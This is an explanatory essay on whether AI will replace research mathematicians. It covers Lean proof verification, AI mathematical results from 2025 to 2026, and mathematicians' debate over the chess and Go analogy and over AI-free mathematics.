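# Will AI replace professional mathematicians? The comparison with chess and Go

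## What mathematicians do, and what machines can now do in chess, Go and mathematics

Whether artificial intelligence (AI) will replace professional mathematicians became a practical question in 2026, when AI systems began to settle problems that had defeated specialists for decades. People who debate it often compare mathematics with chess and Go, the East Asian game of surrounding territory. Computers overtook the best human players at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016, yet people still earn a living by playing both. Some commentators take this history as a sign that the mathematical profession will decline, while others find hope in it. Both views depend on what mathematicians do, how the game programs came to win, and what AI has proved.

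### The work of a research mathematician

Research mathematicians are paid, usually by a university, to find new mathematics, and nearly all of them also teach. During term, teaching comes first, including lectures, office hours, and setting and marking exams. They also supervise doctoral students, for whom they have to find problems hard enough for a thesis but easy enough to finish in a few years. They attend seminars, sit on hiring committees, write reference letters and referee papers for journals, which means judging, unpaid, whether colleagues' work is correct and worth publishing. By the spring of 2026, referees were already struggling to keep up with human-written papers, and AI-generated ones were adding to their workload, as Castelvecchi (2026) described in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* Mathematicians do research in the remaining hours and during vacations,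 and spend much of that time on ideas that fail.

A mathematician's career starts with a doctorate, followed by one or more temporary research posts, and a minority then get a permanent job. Goldberg reports in *Mathematics and AI* (2026) that each faculty opening in Oxford's computer science department draws many hundreds of applications. Mathematicians judge one another largely by their record in solving open problems.

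Solving a problem in mathematics means finding a proof, an argument that starts from agreed assumptions (axioms) and earlier results and reaches its conclusion by steps that leave no room for exceptions. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers is a short example. Multiplying together the primes in any finite list and adding one gives a number that leaves remainder one when divided by any prime on the list. Its prime factors are therefore missing from the list, so no finite list contains every prime.

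Checking many cases does not prove a statement about infinitely many. Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. By 1993 computers had confirmed it for every exponent up to four million, but it was still a conjecture, a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved, until Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. A conjecture is one kind of open problem, a precisely stated question that nobody has answered.

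Mathematicians also have to think of questions and invent the concepts needed to ask them. They use the term "theory building" for making new definitions and frameworks, as opposed to answering existing questions. Group theory, now the standard language for symmetry, grew out of attempts to explain why no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree.

### Three meanings of "replace"

"Replace" can mean three things. Machines have *surpassed* people at a task when they do it better than the best humans. Machines have *displaced* people when nobody pays people to do the task any more because machines do it. People have *abandoned* a task when they stop doing it, paid or unpaid, and the skill dies out.

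Surpassing, displacement and abandonment can happen separately. Motorcycles surpassed sprinters long ago, but athletics meets still pay sprinters. Electronic machines displaced the clerks, called "computers", who calculated astronomical and ballistic tables, but plenty of people can still do long division. The slide rule has been almost completely abandoned, since engineers gave it up in the 1970s and few people under sixty can use one. So a forecast that AI will soon surpass mathematicians does not by itself imply anything about their salaries, which depend on what universities are paying for. Mathematics could even be abandoned before mathematicians are displaced, if posts survived in a subject that students no longer wanted to learn. From here on, the three words have only the meanings given above.

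### How engines came to beat people

An engine is a program that plays chess or Go. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997, mainly by search. It examined the legal moves in a position, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on, at up to about 200 million positions a second. It scored the position at the end of each sequence of moves with a formula that its programmers had built with help from grandmasters, then chose the move that led to the best score against the strongest replies.

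This approach fell short in Go for almost two more decades. A typical Go position has around 250 legal moves, against about 35 in chess, and nobody could write down a good formula for judging who was ahead. AlphaGo, from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, handled both problems with neural networks, which are programs that programmers tune with examples instead of writing rule by rule. One network proposed plausible moves, which cut down the search, and another estimated the chance of winning. DeepMind trained AlphaGo first on games between strong human players and then on games against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Experts at first took its 37th move in the second game for a mistake. "Move 37" has since become a byword for a machine finding something good that human custom had ruled out.

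DeepMind then stopped training on human games. In self-play, a program starts with the rules and more or less random moves, plays against itself, adjusts its networks toward the choices that led to wins, and repeats this millions of times. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go this way, won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. The same year its successor AlphaZero taught itself chess within hours and, in a hundred-game match with the leading engine Stockfish, won 28 games and drew the rest. Freely available engines such as Stockfish and the Go program KataGo are now far stronger than any human player.

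Self-play depends on the rules of a board game determining who won as soon as the game ends, without a human judge, so that a program can score as many games as its computers can play. For most of its history, mathematics had no comparable automatic check, since only an expert could tell a good proof from a bad one.

### What a Lean check establishes

Lean comes close to supplying that missing judge. It is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, which Leo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013. The user writes a statement and a formal proof, which spells out the argument down to the rules of logic. A small program called Lean's kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows. Users can draw on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

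Until recently, people had to write formal proofs by hand. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. AI systems now do most of the work of translating proofs into formal language. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, also learned to find proofs itself, much as AlphaZero learned to play games. It attempted problems in Lean and was trained on the proofs that Lean's checker accepted.

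A successful check establishes that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, but it does not establish that the statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of the number theorist Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line example. The code appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem for the natural numbers, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the code is valid but the statement is false. This mistake would do little harm, because no proof of the false statement could pass the check. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove than the intended theorem are more worrying, and they can be hard to spot in long definitions. To confirm that a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups (a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry) states the right theorem, a person would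 have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions.

According to the Xena post and the verifiers who later applied its tests, three further questions remain: whether the code runs through Lean without errors, whether it proves the advertised theorem, and whether a bug in the kernel could have let a false proof through. Of the 290 results with Lean code that OpenAI released in October 2026, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. De Moura documented a kernel bug of this kind in August 2026, so careful verifiers also check proofs with independently written kernels.

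Readers may learn nothing even from a proof that passes every test. Goldberg compares a Lean proof to walking directions that specify each footstep and each pebble to avoid, so that the walker arrives without having learned the route. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, uses the word *digestion* for the explaining, refereeing, publishing and absorbing that must follow after a person or a machine finds a proof.

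### A timeline of AI results in mathematics

- July 2025: Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, which was enough for a gold medal.
- May 2026: An internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a 1946 guess about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called it "arguably the best known problem" in its field, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*.
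- July 2026: Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. The conjecture, which Goldberg dates to 1884, gave a simple test for when one can undo a polynomial map with another polynomial map. The counterexample takes a few lines, and anyone can check it.
- August 2026: OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had "solved ten major open problems", in the company's words.
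- September 4, 2026: Anthropic announced a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It ran to 13 million lines, which AI produced in 11 days. The theorem was not new; the formal proof was.
- September 8, 2026: OpenAI published a proof, with Lean code, that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid.
- Early October 2026: OpenAI released hundreds of papers at once. Goldberg counted 372 major problems among them and the Xena post 722 papers, about 45 percent with some Lean code. The authors of three papers without Lean code have since withdrawn them over a sign error.
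- November 20, 2026: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The same day he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a proof of Navier–Stokes breakdown with no outside force.

The two Navier–Stokes results answer different questions. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. One is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, or "blow up", in finite time. The official wording allows a proof of breakdown to include a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) therefore presented the September proof as a solution, while Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, called this route to the prize "a controversial loophole". Credit was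 also disputed, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had announced closely related results about twelve hours before OpenAI.

Their November proof removed the force, which closed the loophole. They numerically built an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at ever smaller scales, then used rigorous estimates to show that an exact solution lies close by. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that specialists had expected this method might work. The proof has a Lean formalization. Tao considers the paper's overall strategy clear, but turning it into a properly written proof will take more work.

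The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that the primes never stray too far from the predictable average rate at which they thin out along the number line. Alpöge's proof was released without a readable paper, as 17 million lines of Lean, or about 250,000 pages by the count in Forshaw's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (2026). Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on all four of the points that the Xena post had raised. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. No one had to worry about a doctored statement, because the formal wording was in Mathlib well before anyone had a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that put it there. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues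 at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. It passed the same kinds of test on Rubinstein's machines, as *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

Castelvecchi reported in May 2026 that AI models produced proofs of at most three or four pages, and a Google researcher told him that they could not produce a hundred-page proof. Lean is far wordier than ordinary mathematics, so page counts in the two are not directly comparable, but the limit lasted only months. Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the November proof may be mathematics' Move 37. Such results answer questions that people had already stated, and how much of the rest of a mathematician's research they cover is a separate question.

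The Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded a prize for either problem. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and broad acceptance among mathematicians, according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). On December 4, the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) tied that acceptance to human understanding as well as correctness. The Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in the early 2000s, is still the only one of the seven problems for which the institute has awarded a prize.

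Four of the seven Millennium Prize Problems were still open in early December 2026. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The Hodge conjecture concerns which features of certain geometric shapes come from algebraic equations, and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture concerns the rational solutions of the equations that define elliptic curves. The Yang–Mills mass gap problem is to explain why the lightest particle predicted by Yang–Mills theory should have a mass above zero.

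## The prediction that mathematics will follow chess and Go

Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician at Rutgers University, announced in *Opinion 196* (June 2026) that "Math is joining Chess and Go". He wrote it a few weeks after an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. He predicts that very soon machines will do all the nontrivial mathematics and people will prove theorems only for fun, in their spare time. He excepts perhaps fifty "math grandmasters", a number he does not explain, who will stay professional and play one another in tournaments.

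Zeilberger had expected something like this for a decade. In *Opinion 149* (2016), a week after AlphaGo finished its match against Lee Sedol, he listed tic-tac-toe, checkers, chess and Go and put mathematics next. He thought then that machines would need human help for another fifty years at most, and perhaps far less. He also welcomes the change, which is a reason for some caution about his timing. He finds much of current pure mathematics baroque and meaningless, and he complains of snobbery among his colleagues. He hopes that mathematics done by computers will no longer require absolute certainty, and that a probability very close to one will be enough.

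### Earlier forecasts and what became of them

People have paired chess with mathematics since the first years of AI research. On November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon gave a speech, prepared with Allen Newell, to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. It was published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. The two had written a program with J. C. Shaw that found proofs of theorems, and a few other programs could play basic chess. Based on this work, they made four predictions for the next ten years, which Conversable Economist (2020) reprints. They predicted that a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, and that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". The other two predictions concerned music and psychology.

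Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, nearly thirty years after the deadline, and the theorem took longer. Computers contributed to some famous proofs in the meantime. In 1977 mathematicians settled the four-color theorem, which states that four colors are enough for any flat map, with a program that worked through a long list of cases, but people had devised the argument and written the program. As late as 2020, Kevin Buzzard said in Quanta Magazine's *How Close Are Computers to Automating Mathematical Reasoning?* that computers "have never solved a hard problem on their own" and that mathematicians would not take much interest until they did. The unit distance result clearly fits Simon and Newell's description, so their second prediction came true in May 2026 at the latest, more than 58 years late.

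In an email exchange sixteen months after Deep Blue's win, Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that, in the same position, he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998).

The philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a sceptic of the period, made a worse prediction. In a 1964 book that Zeilberger read as a teenager, Bar-Hillel reported that a machine had once beaten the checkers champion of Connecticut and then lost the rematch. He thought a machine might conceivably become world champion at checkers, but never at chess.

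Paul Cohen went further than Simon and Newell but gave no date. Cohen, who had won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize for mathematicians under forty, for his work in logic, reportedly said in the 1970s that computers would one day replace mathematicians. That report is second-hand, but Math Scholar's *Computer theorem prover verifies sophisticated new result* (2021) includes a direct recollection of a 1983 conversation in which Cohen was convinced that the future of mathematics lay in artificial intelligence. Around the same time, another leading mathematician, Paul Halmos, thought that computers had no role in pure mathematics. ThatsMaths' *Will mathematicians be replaced by computers?* (2020) compares the two opinions and suggests that the truth lies somewhere between them.

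In "Rough Structure and Classification", an essay from about 2000, the Cambridge mathematician and Fields medalist Timothy Gowers described three stages. In the first, already under way, computers did dull calculations. Next, with databases of mathematical concepts and methods of proof, they would become very helpful without threatening anyone. Within a century they would be better than people at proving theorems. He later gave 2099 as the date. He expected the middle stage to be a golden age in which mathematicians "do all the fun parts", but he told Quanta Magazine that it would "last a very short time" because machines with enough data would learn to do those parts too. In *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, a post on his newsletter Silicon Reckoner, the Columbia number theorist Michael Harris quotes Gowers's prediction that mathematicians would be left to operate theorem-proving machines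 and "to find interesting applications for them". Harris comments that for his purposes this is the same as mathematics without mathematicians.

Gowers appears to have been much too cautious. If the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a fair sign of what machines can do with a problem that people have already stated, they reached his third stage more than seventy years early, when the golden age had hardly begun. The proof came six years after Buzzard's remark.

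The forecasts were wrong by decades, some too early and others too late. Their record gives some support to the idea that machines eventually overtake people at tasks that experts thought only humans could do, although people tend to remember the predictions that came true. It does not support a forecast about jobs, because Simon, Newell and Gowers gave dates for what machines would be able to do, and only Cohen, who gave no date, spoke directly of replacement.

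### The argument step by step

Zeilberger asserts his forecast more than he argues for it. The reasoning behind it, and behind similar forecasts by others, goes roughly as follows.

1. People used to think that playing chess and Go well took intuition, which machines lacked.
2. Machines surpassed the best players once they had a clear signal of success, namely whether a program had won.
3. Proof checkers such as Lean now provide a clear signal in mathematics, namely whether a proof is valid.
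4. So machines will surpass research mathematicians.
5. Once they have, a human who works alongside a machine adds nothing.
6. So hardly anyone will earn a living from mathematics.

Steps 1 to 4 are about machines surpassing people, and step 6 is about machines replacing them. Step 5 has to connect the two, because a machine that beats any mathematician working alone might still do better with a mathematician's help. Chess players explored this for some years in teams of one human and one engine, until engines became so strong that the human no longer helped.

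The claim about signals fits Go better than chess, because Deep Blue won without self-play. AlphaProof is the closest parallel to self-play in mathematics. Mathematicians had noticed the resemblance to these games before the breakthroughs of 2026. At the Joint Mathematics Meetings in Seattle in January 2025, Lev Reyzin showed a slide that read "Proofs are amenable to chess techniques", followed by "Our Days are Numbered". He was paraphrasing another researcher, according to computer scientist Lance Fortnow's blog post *Our Days Are Numbered* (Computational Complexity, 2025).

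It is less certain that checkable proofs made the general-purpose models so good at mathematics. Timothy Chow questioned this on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, in a message that Harris reproduces in Silicon Reckoner. Chow wrote that language models learn from an enormous quantity of text, and that nobody rewards them during that training for true mathematical statements or punishes them for false ones. Lean's library is a tiny part of the text. He found it astounding that models with so little feedback on correctness produce advanced proofs that are usually correct. Tony Feng, a mathematician who has trained models, told Harris that outsiders overestimate how much of the skill comes from deliberate training. He thinks that, to a first approximation, it comes from matching statistical patterns on a huge scale.

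Another member of the list asked Claude Fable Chow's question, and its reply contradicted Chow. It cited a paper on R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by giving it many problems with answers a computer could check and reinforcing its successes. According to the reply, current models do something like AlphaZero's practice on top of what they have learned from text. Harris points out that the R1 paper dates from January 2025 and is little evidence of how newer systems are trained, because the companies keep their methods secret.

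The dispute affects how far the forecast extends. If practice on checkable problems produced the skill, the parallel with Go is close, but the skill may weaken where answers cannot be checked, such as in deciding which definition is fruitful or which question deserves ten years of work. If Chow and Feng are right, the parallel with self-play is looser, but the forecast is stronger because AI's ability would not be tied to tasks with verifiable answers. In either case, AI could go on proving theorems that people cannot. The evidence on whether it can go beyond stated questions is a separate matter.

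Chess and Go give less support to the last two steps of the prediction. Chess is a precedent for human partners adding nothing to a machine's play, but it still has professional players decades after Deep Blue. So anyone who infers from engines that mathematicians will lose their salaries must also assume, without evidence from either game, that universities pay mathematicians for the theorems they prove and will stop when a machine proves them more cheaply.

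### Harris's syllogism

Harris regards the idea of mathematics without mathematicians as absurd. In *Knowledge Collapse*, a June 2026 essay for *Boston Review*, Harris writes that versions of this syllogism have been circulating among mathematicians with growing urgency: people said that AI could never solve Go, but AlphaZero did; Go is a game, and mathematics is also a game; therefore AI will "solve" math.

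The joke is mainly in the fourth line, that mathematics is a game. Harris has just quoted two prize-winning Belgian mathematicians who described their work in similar terms. One of them, Pierre Deligne, chose mathematics when he learned that one could earn a living "by playing". But an enjoyable activity is not necessarily a game like Go, which has fixed rules, an opponent and a final score. The word "solve" is also inaccurate. Game theorists call a game solved when they know how it ends if both sides play perfectly, and nobody knows that for full-sized Go. AlphaZero only plays it better than people do, and mathematics has no final position at which a player could stop.

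Zeilberger had already put the same premise forward in earnest in 2016. He wrote that pure mathematicians say they want to discover the truth but in fact play an artificial game called "rigorous proof", in which they compete to break records. His example was a $10,000 prize that Paul Erdős had promised for a better estimate of how large the gaps between primes can get. Ron Graham paid it out to two competing sets of winners. Zeilberger considered the improvement an athletic feat, like taking a second off the record for the mile when a slow car can beat any runner.

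The serious version of the argument needs only an automatic test of whether a machine has succeeded. A proof checker provides that test whether or not mathematics is a game, so Harris's parody does not weaken the forecast that machines will surpass mathematicians. Whether mathematics is a game does matter for Zeilberger's fifty grandmasters. People pay to watch chess players because chess is a contest, and a mathematical tournament circuit would need the same kind of audience. If mathematics is not a contest, even those fifty posts look doubtful.

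### Three forecasts from the summer of 2026

Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal on July 23, 2026, is the best-known mathematician to predict the end of the profession in its current form. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he expects AI to be better than mathematicians at doing mathematics within two years. He has stopped taking graduate students because he worries that a student who starts a conventional project now may be preparing for a career that will not exist. He ended his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians by predicting that machines would also propose conjectures and insightful definitions, according to Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

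Some of Tsimerman's colleagues think that theory building will stay out of reach for AI. In an interview with Understanding AI, Tsimerman replied that people had made similar claims before. They had said that a machine could talk but would never do mathematics, and later that it could win contests but would never do research. Zeilberger drew much the same lesson from Bar-Hillel, but the failure of past objections does not show that the next one will fail too. Tsimerman's reply still carries some weight because he has done this kind of work himself. Peter Sarnak, who supervised his doctorate, describes him as a theory builder as well as a problem solver.

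Tsimerman now works on OpenAI's safety team, a move he announced on the day he received the medal. OpenAI gains when people believe that its models will outdo mathematicians. However, he had already raised the alarm in public by early May, and he says that he wants to use the attention to steer people into AI safety. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he had helped to organize a gathering of about forty mathematicians at OpenAI to discuss education and research on the assumption that AI will at some point be "robustly superhuman" at research mathematics. One participant, Drew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wondered whether mathematicians were "just the canaries in the coal mine" for other occupations.

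Sergiu Klainerman, a Princeton mathematician known for his work on black holes, called Tsimerman's predictions irresponsible because of their "demoralizing effect on young mathematicians". He also thinks they rest on a mistake about what mathematics is for. Such predictions could be partly self-fulfilling, because if well-known supervisors stop taking students, the profession will shrink whether or not the machines turn out as they expect.

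Tsimerman also fears that people may stop wanting to do mathematics. He says of research that "when you're zoomed in, you just want to win", and in May he wrote that many mathematicians mainly enjoy solving problems and might not want to continue if they could no longer do so. This would be closer to mathematicians abandoning the field than being displaced from it, and it is a gloomier prospect than Zeilberger's picture of contented amateurs.

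Matt Baker, a professor at Georgia Tech, wrote the blog post *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* two days after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof. He accepts almost all of the forecast about AI's ability but rejects much of what others infer from it. He expects AI to be as creative as the most creative living mathematicians "pretty soon", and probably much more so, but he thinks people will go on doing mathematics for the same reason they still play chess. He expects human mathematicians to remain part of the research process for a while at least, though their role may shift from creating knowledge to being its "facilitators and curators".

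Baker thinks many jobs could last because most universities employ large numbers of mathematicians mainly to teach the many undergraduates who take mathematics classes. Hiring and promotion committees have used theorems as a proxy for other qualities, such as the ability to think clearly and to train students, but this is failing now that machines can produce theorems. He expects good teaching and exposition to count for more and research ability alone to stop being enough. On this view, the missing premise, that mathematicians are paid for theorems, is largely false. Fortnow was less reassured by the need for teachers, writing "Don't be so sure" about a colleague's remark at the Seattle meeting that universities would at least still need mathematicians to teach the courses.

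The fullest defence of the claim that humans will have nothing to add comes from Fernando Borretti, a software engineer, who published *Mathematics Without Mathematicians* on his blog on August 2, the day after OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten open problems. He goes through the roles that mathematicians have proposed for themselves and asks why AI could not take each of them too. He predicts that machines will develop better taste in choosing problems, until a person who directs a machine gets worse results than one who pays for the computing and leaves it alone. He also expects machines to teach better than people and to be "better architects than us" when arranging their discoveries into a coherent body of theory.

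That leaves the role of student, in which people would learn what the machines have found. Borretti thinks this role will last only until the frontier is so far from elementary mathematics that nobody can reach it in a lifetime, even in a narrow specialty. He also doesn't expect employers to insist on human understanding. He predicts that AI will use the new mathematics to do science and the new science to do engineering, and that firms that keep people involved to understand it all will lose to firms that don't.

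All of these answers depend on machines surpassing people at the role in question, and Borretti offers no evidence about taste or exposition comparable to the evidence about proofs. In a closing note, he concedes that he phrased everything as definite for simplicity, and that the best argument against him is that training by trial and reward may work well for formal mathematics and code but badly for tasks that nobody can check. He doubts that this limit will last, given the money and talent directed at it. He also says none of it is inevitable, since people could choose not to build such systems. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT accept his starting point and write that language models can produce a decent result within an hour with little or no human help. In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), they still expect the profession to turn toward judgment, communication and deep understanding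 instead of becoming obsolete.

Borretti also doubts that mathematics would survive as a pastime. When AI took over much of programming, he expected to keep writing code by hand for pleasure, and he does. But people who used to discuss compilers now discuss how to manage AI agents, and he wonders whether anyone would care if he designed a new programming language. He thinks very few people keep up a demanding activity for long on private enjoyment alone. Zeilberger's amateurs would therefore need to take an interest in one another's work, which nobody can guarantee.

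The only consolation Borretti finds interesting is that human chess survived stronger engines, but he rejects it. He argues that a chess engine puts nobody out of business because it is of no use outside the game, whereas science depends on mathematics and will have a use for a machine that does it faster and more cheaply. If he is right, the comparison with chess makes the prospects of paid mathematicians look better than they are.

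## The hope that human mathematics will survive as human chess has, and the objection that mathematics is useful

Unlike Borretti, other people who write about AI and mathematics take comfort in the survival of human chess. People still play chess, study it and watch grandmasters play one another, long after engines surpassed human players. These writers hope that people will likewise go on doing mathematics after machines have surpassed them.

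In *Blackboards, chessboards and AIs*, an essay written after the unit distance result, Isabel Dahlgren (2026) expects AI to become "dramatically better" than mathematicians, as engines are better than chess players, and she welcomes this. She expects mathematicians to get answers to questions they want settled before they die, and supposes they will understand most of those answers. Experts find most of Stockfish's moves standard and only a few surprising, and she thinks proofs from a mathematical engine may be similar. She says mathematics has never had so much attention or funding, which reminds her of chess after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. She follows Tao in thinking that digesting proofs will become the bottleneck once machines can find and check them. Because this takes expert knowledge, there may be more openings for mathematicians than before.

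In Dahlgren's picture, mathematicians would let AI solve the problems and concentrate on the "distinctly human aspects" of the subject, which is closer to annotating chess games than to playing them. This differs from what happened in chess, where players still choose their own moves, under rules that forbid engines during the game. Chess shows that people will keep doing something they enjoy after a machine does it better, but not that anyone will pay them to explain the machine's results.

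In *Math after AI*, a Windows on Theory post of August 24, 2026, Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, mentions that chess is "actually thriving", but he bases his optimism more on the history of patronage. Archimedes advised King Hiero II, the Medicis supported Galileo, and Newton had a job at the Royal Mint. States began paying scientists for pure research only from the seventeenth century on, through royal academies and research universities. Barak concludes that the funding of mathematics has changed before and can change again. He also recalls that Italian mathematicians of the sixteenth century won jobs through equation-solving duels, so they kept formulas such as the solution of the cubic secret. Those duels may be the closest mathematics has come to a chess circuit, although the winners earned their living from the jobs, not from spectators.

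### Keeping AI out of mathematics

Human chess depends on a ban on engines during play, and the mathematician Max Weinreich wants something similar for mathematics. In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) argues for "total opposition" to the use of AI in the subject. He drafted the essay in the last week of July, soon after Ronnie Cheng and two colleagues reported a test of an AI system called Danus. Cheng had written but not yet released a paper in matroid theory, a branch of combinatorics. Danus solved the same problem and wrote an equivalent proof without having seen the paper.

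Weinreich starts from the geometer William Thurston's observation that mathematicians value doing mathematics for its own sake. They invite one another to speak about their latest results, however minor, and often avoid competing over a problem because it is important. He compares them to athletes, whose job is less to win than to play their sport well. He argues that a published paper matters because it certifies that its author did the work and came to understand a piece of mathematics, and that it will no longer certify this once AI can write the paper.

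Weinreich illustrates the danger with an old chess trick. A novice plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. This guarantees either one win and one loss or two draws, but nobody would think the win meant anything. Weinreich fears that people will merely relay AI's work in the same way if AI both writes the proofs and digests them. He points out that Tao's own digestion of the Jacobian counterexample reported ideas Tao got from an AI. If that is typical, there may be few of the openings that Dahlgren hopes for.

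Weinreich proposes that mathematics departments set anti-AI policies for student work, reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid AI, and give AI-free papers more credit in tenure decisions. National and international institutions would fund prizes and conferences for "natural mathematics". If AI use becomes widespread, he would have journals replace authorship with co-ownership. Anyone who could show an authoritative understanding of a paper, even after publication, could claim a share in it, and journals would set the standards for judging such claims. He admits this would take an immense amount of time, since fully explaining one paper can fill a graduate course.

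About 150 mathematicians wrote to him within six weeks, and on September 9 more than a hundred launched the Association for Human Mathematics. Its founding notice (Association for Human Mathematics, 2026) requires members to promise publicly not to work for AI companies or publish text generated by AI models. A third promise, to abstain from AI in "core mathematical activities", is optional. *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026) reports that by October 21 the association had 1,008 members, of whom 654 had pledged to do their research without AI. The remaining third or so had kept the option of using it. Vladimir Lazić describes a stricter personal code in *Where I stand on AI*. He does not use AI in research, referee papers that machines have written, or submit to journals that let machines referee his work.

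*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) places Weinreich at one extreme of a sharply divided profession, with people who promote AI-generated mathematics without any human involvement at the other. His plan is less fanciful than this position may suggest because, as Barak explains, universities largely defer to each research community's judgment of what its members' work is worth. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), Tasmin Chu, another opponent of the AI companies, also sees hiring and refereeing as under the field's own control. If enough mathematicians wanted to favour AI-free work, they could do a good deal to favour it themselves.

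Barak objects that many of the strongest mathematicians in history, from Archimedes to von Neumann, cared deeply about applications, and that anyone who does cannot refuse discoveries because AI helped make them. He therefore doubts that AI-free mathematics has a future as an academic field. He also asks whether an AI-free paper could cite a result that had used AI. Weinreich's essay does not answer this, and the question will become more awkward as machine-proved theorems enter the literature. Barak allows that recreational and competitive mathematics can have their own standards, but, judging from chess, he thinks a complete rejection of AI would be unwise even there.

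Chess partly supports each of these positions. Players prepare with engines and then play without them, so a department that followed chess would let its students learn with AI and examine them without it. The association's two compulsory promises come close to this, because members may consult a machine as long as they write their own papers. Weinreich's policies for students and his preference for AI-free research go further than chess.

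A ban also works only if somebody pays for the work it protects. Chess tournaments can exclude engines because players, sponsors and spectators want to see people play. Reserved posts would protect mathematicians who avoid AI from competition with colleagues who use it, but would not help if a university or government stopped wanting human research. Weinreich asks how mathematicians could persuade politicians to fund them if research no longer required them.

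### Häggström's reply

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström gave a discouraging answer in *On chess and mathematics* (August 2026). He has played club chess since 1980, holds the title of national master, and came second in the Swedish championship for players over fifty that summer.

He grants the hopeful writers nearly everything they say about chess. People quickly lost interest in matches between humans and computers, but they remain as interested as ever in human chess. Engines have helped grandmasters find new opening ideas, which weaker players have copied. But opponents less often go over a game together afterwards, since many prefer to check it with an engine, and cheating has become a bigger problem, though it is contained.

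Häggström's exception is correspondence chess, in which players take days or sometimes weeks over a move. Nobody can stop them from consulting engines, so the rules allow it, and games at the top level almost always end in draws. The 2022 world championship had 17 players and 136 games. One player, Aleksander Dronov, died with ten games unfinished, and the organizers awarded those games to his opponents. The other 126 games were all draws, and ten players shared the title. Häggström thinks this form of chess has "in spirit been killed".

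The example bears on Weinreich's proposal because mathematical research is more like correspondence chess than tournament chess. It takes months or years, and mathematicians do it unsupervised, so a committee with a post reserved for someone who avoids AI would mostly have to take the candidates' word for it. But pupils sit contests like the Mathematical Olympiad under supervision and against a clock, so organizers can keep AI out about as easily as chess arbiters can.

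Häggström thinks chess and mathematics differ mainly in their purpose. He recalls that at a team event in the late 1990s, his team-mate Mats Eriksson urged him to work seriously on his chess before it was too late. Häggström replied that he enjoyed chess and mathematics in much the same way, but only mathematics had also given him academic posts, a good salary and some respect outside a small circle of specialists. Eriksson jokingly called this a fallacy that created a vicious circle. Häggström thinks his reasons were more than personal. By a common estimate, fewer than a hundred players earn a decent income from prizes and appearance fees, and orders of magnitude more people live well from mathematics.

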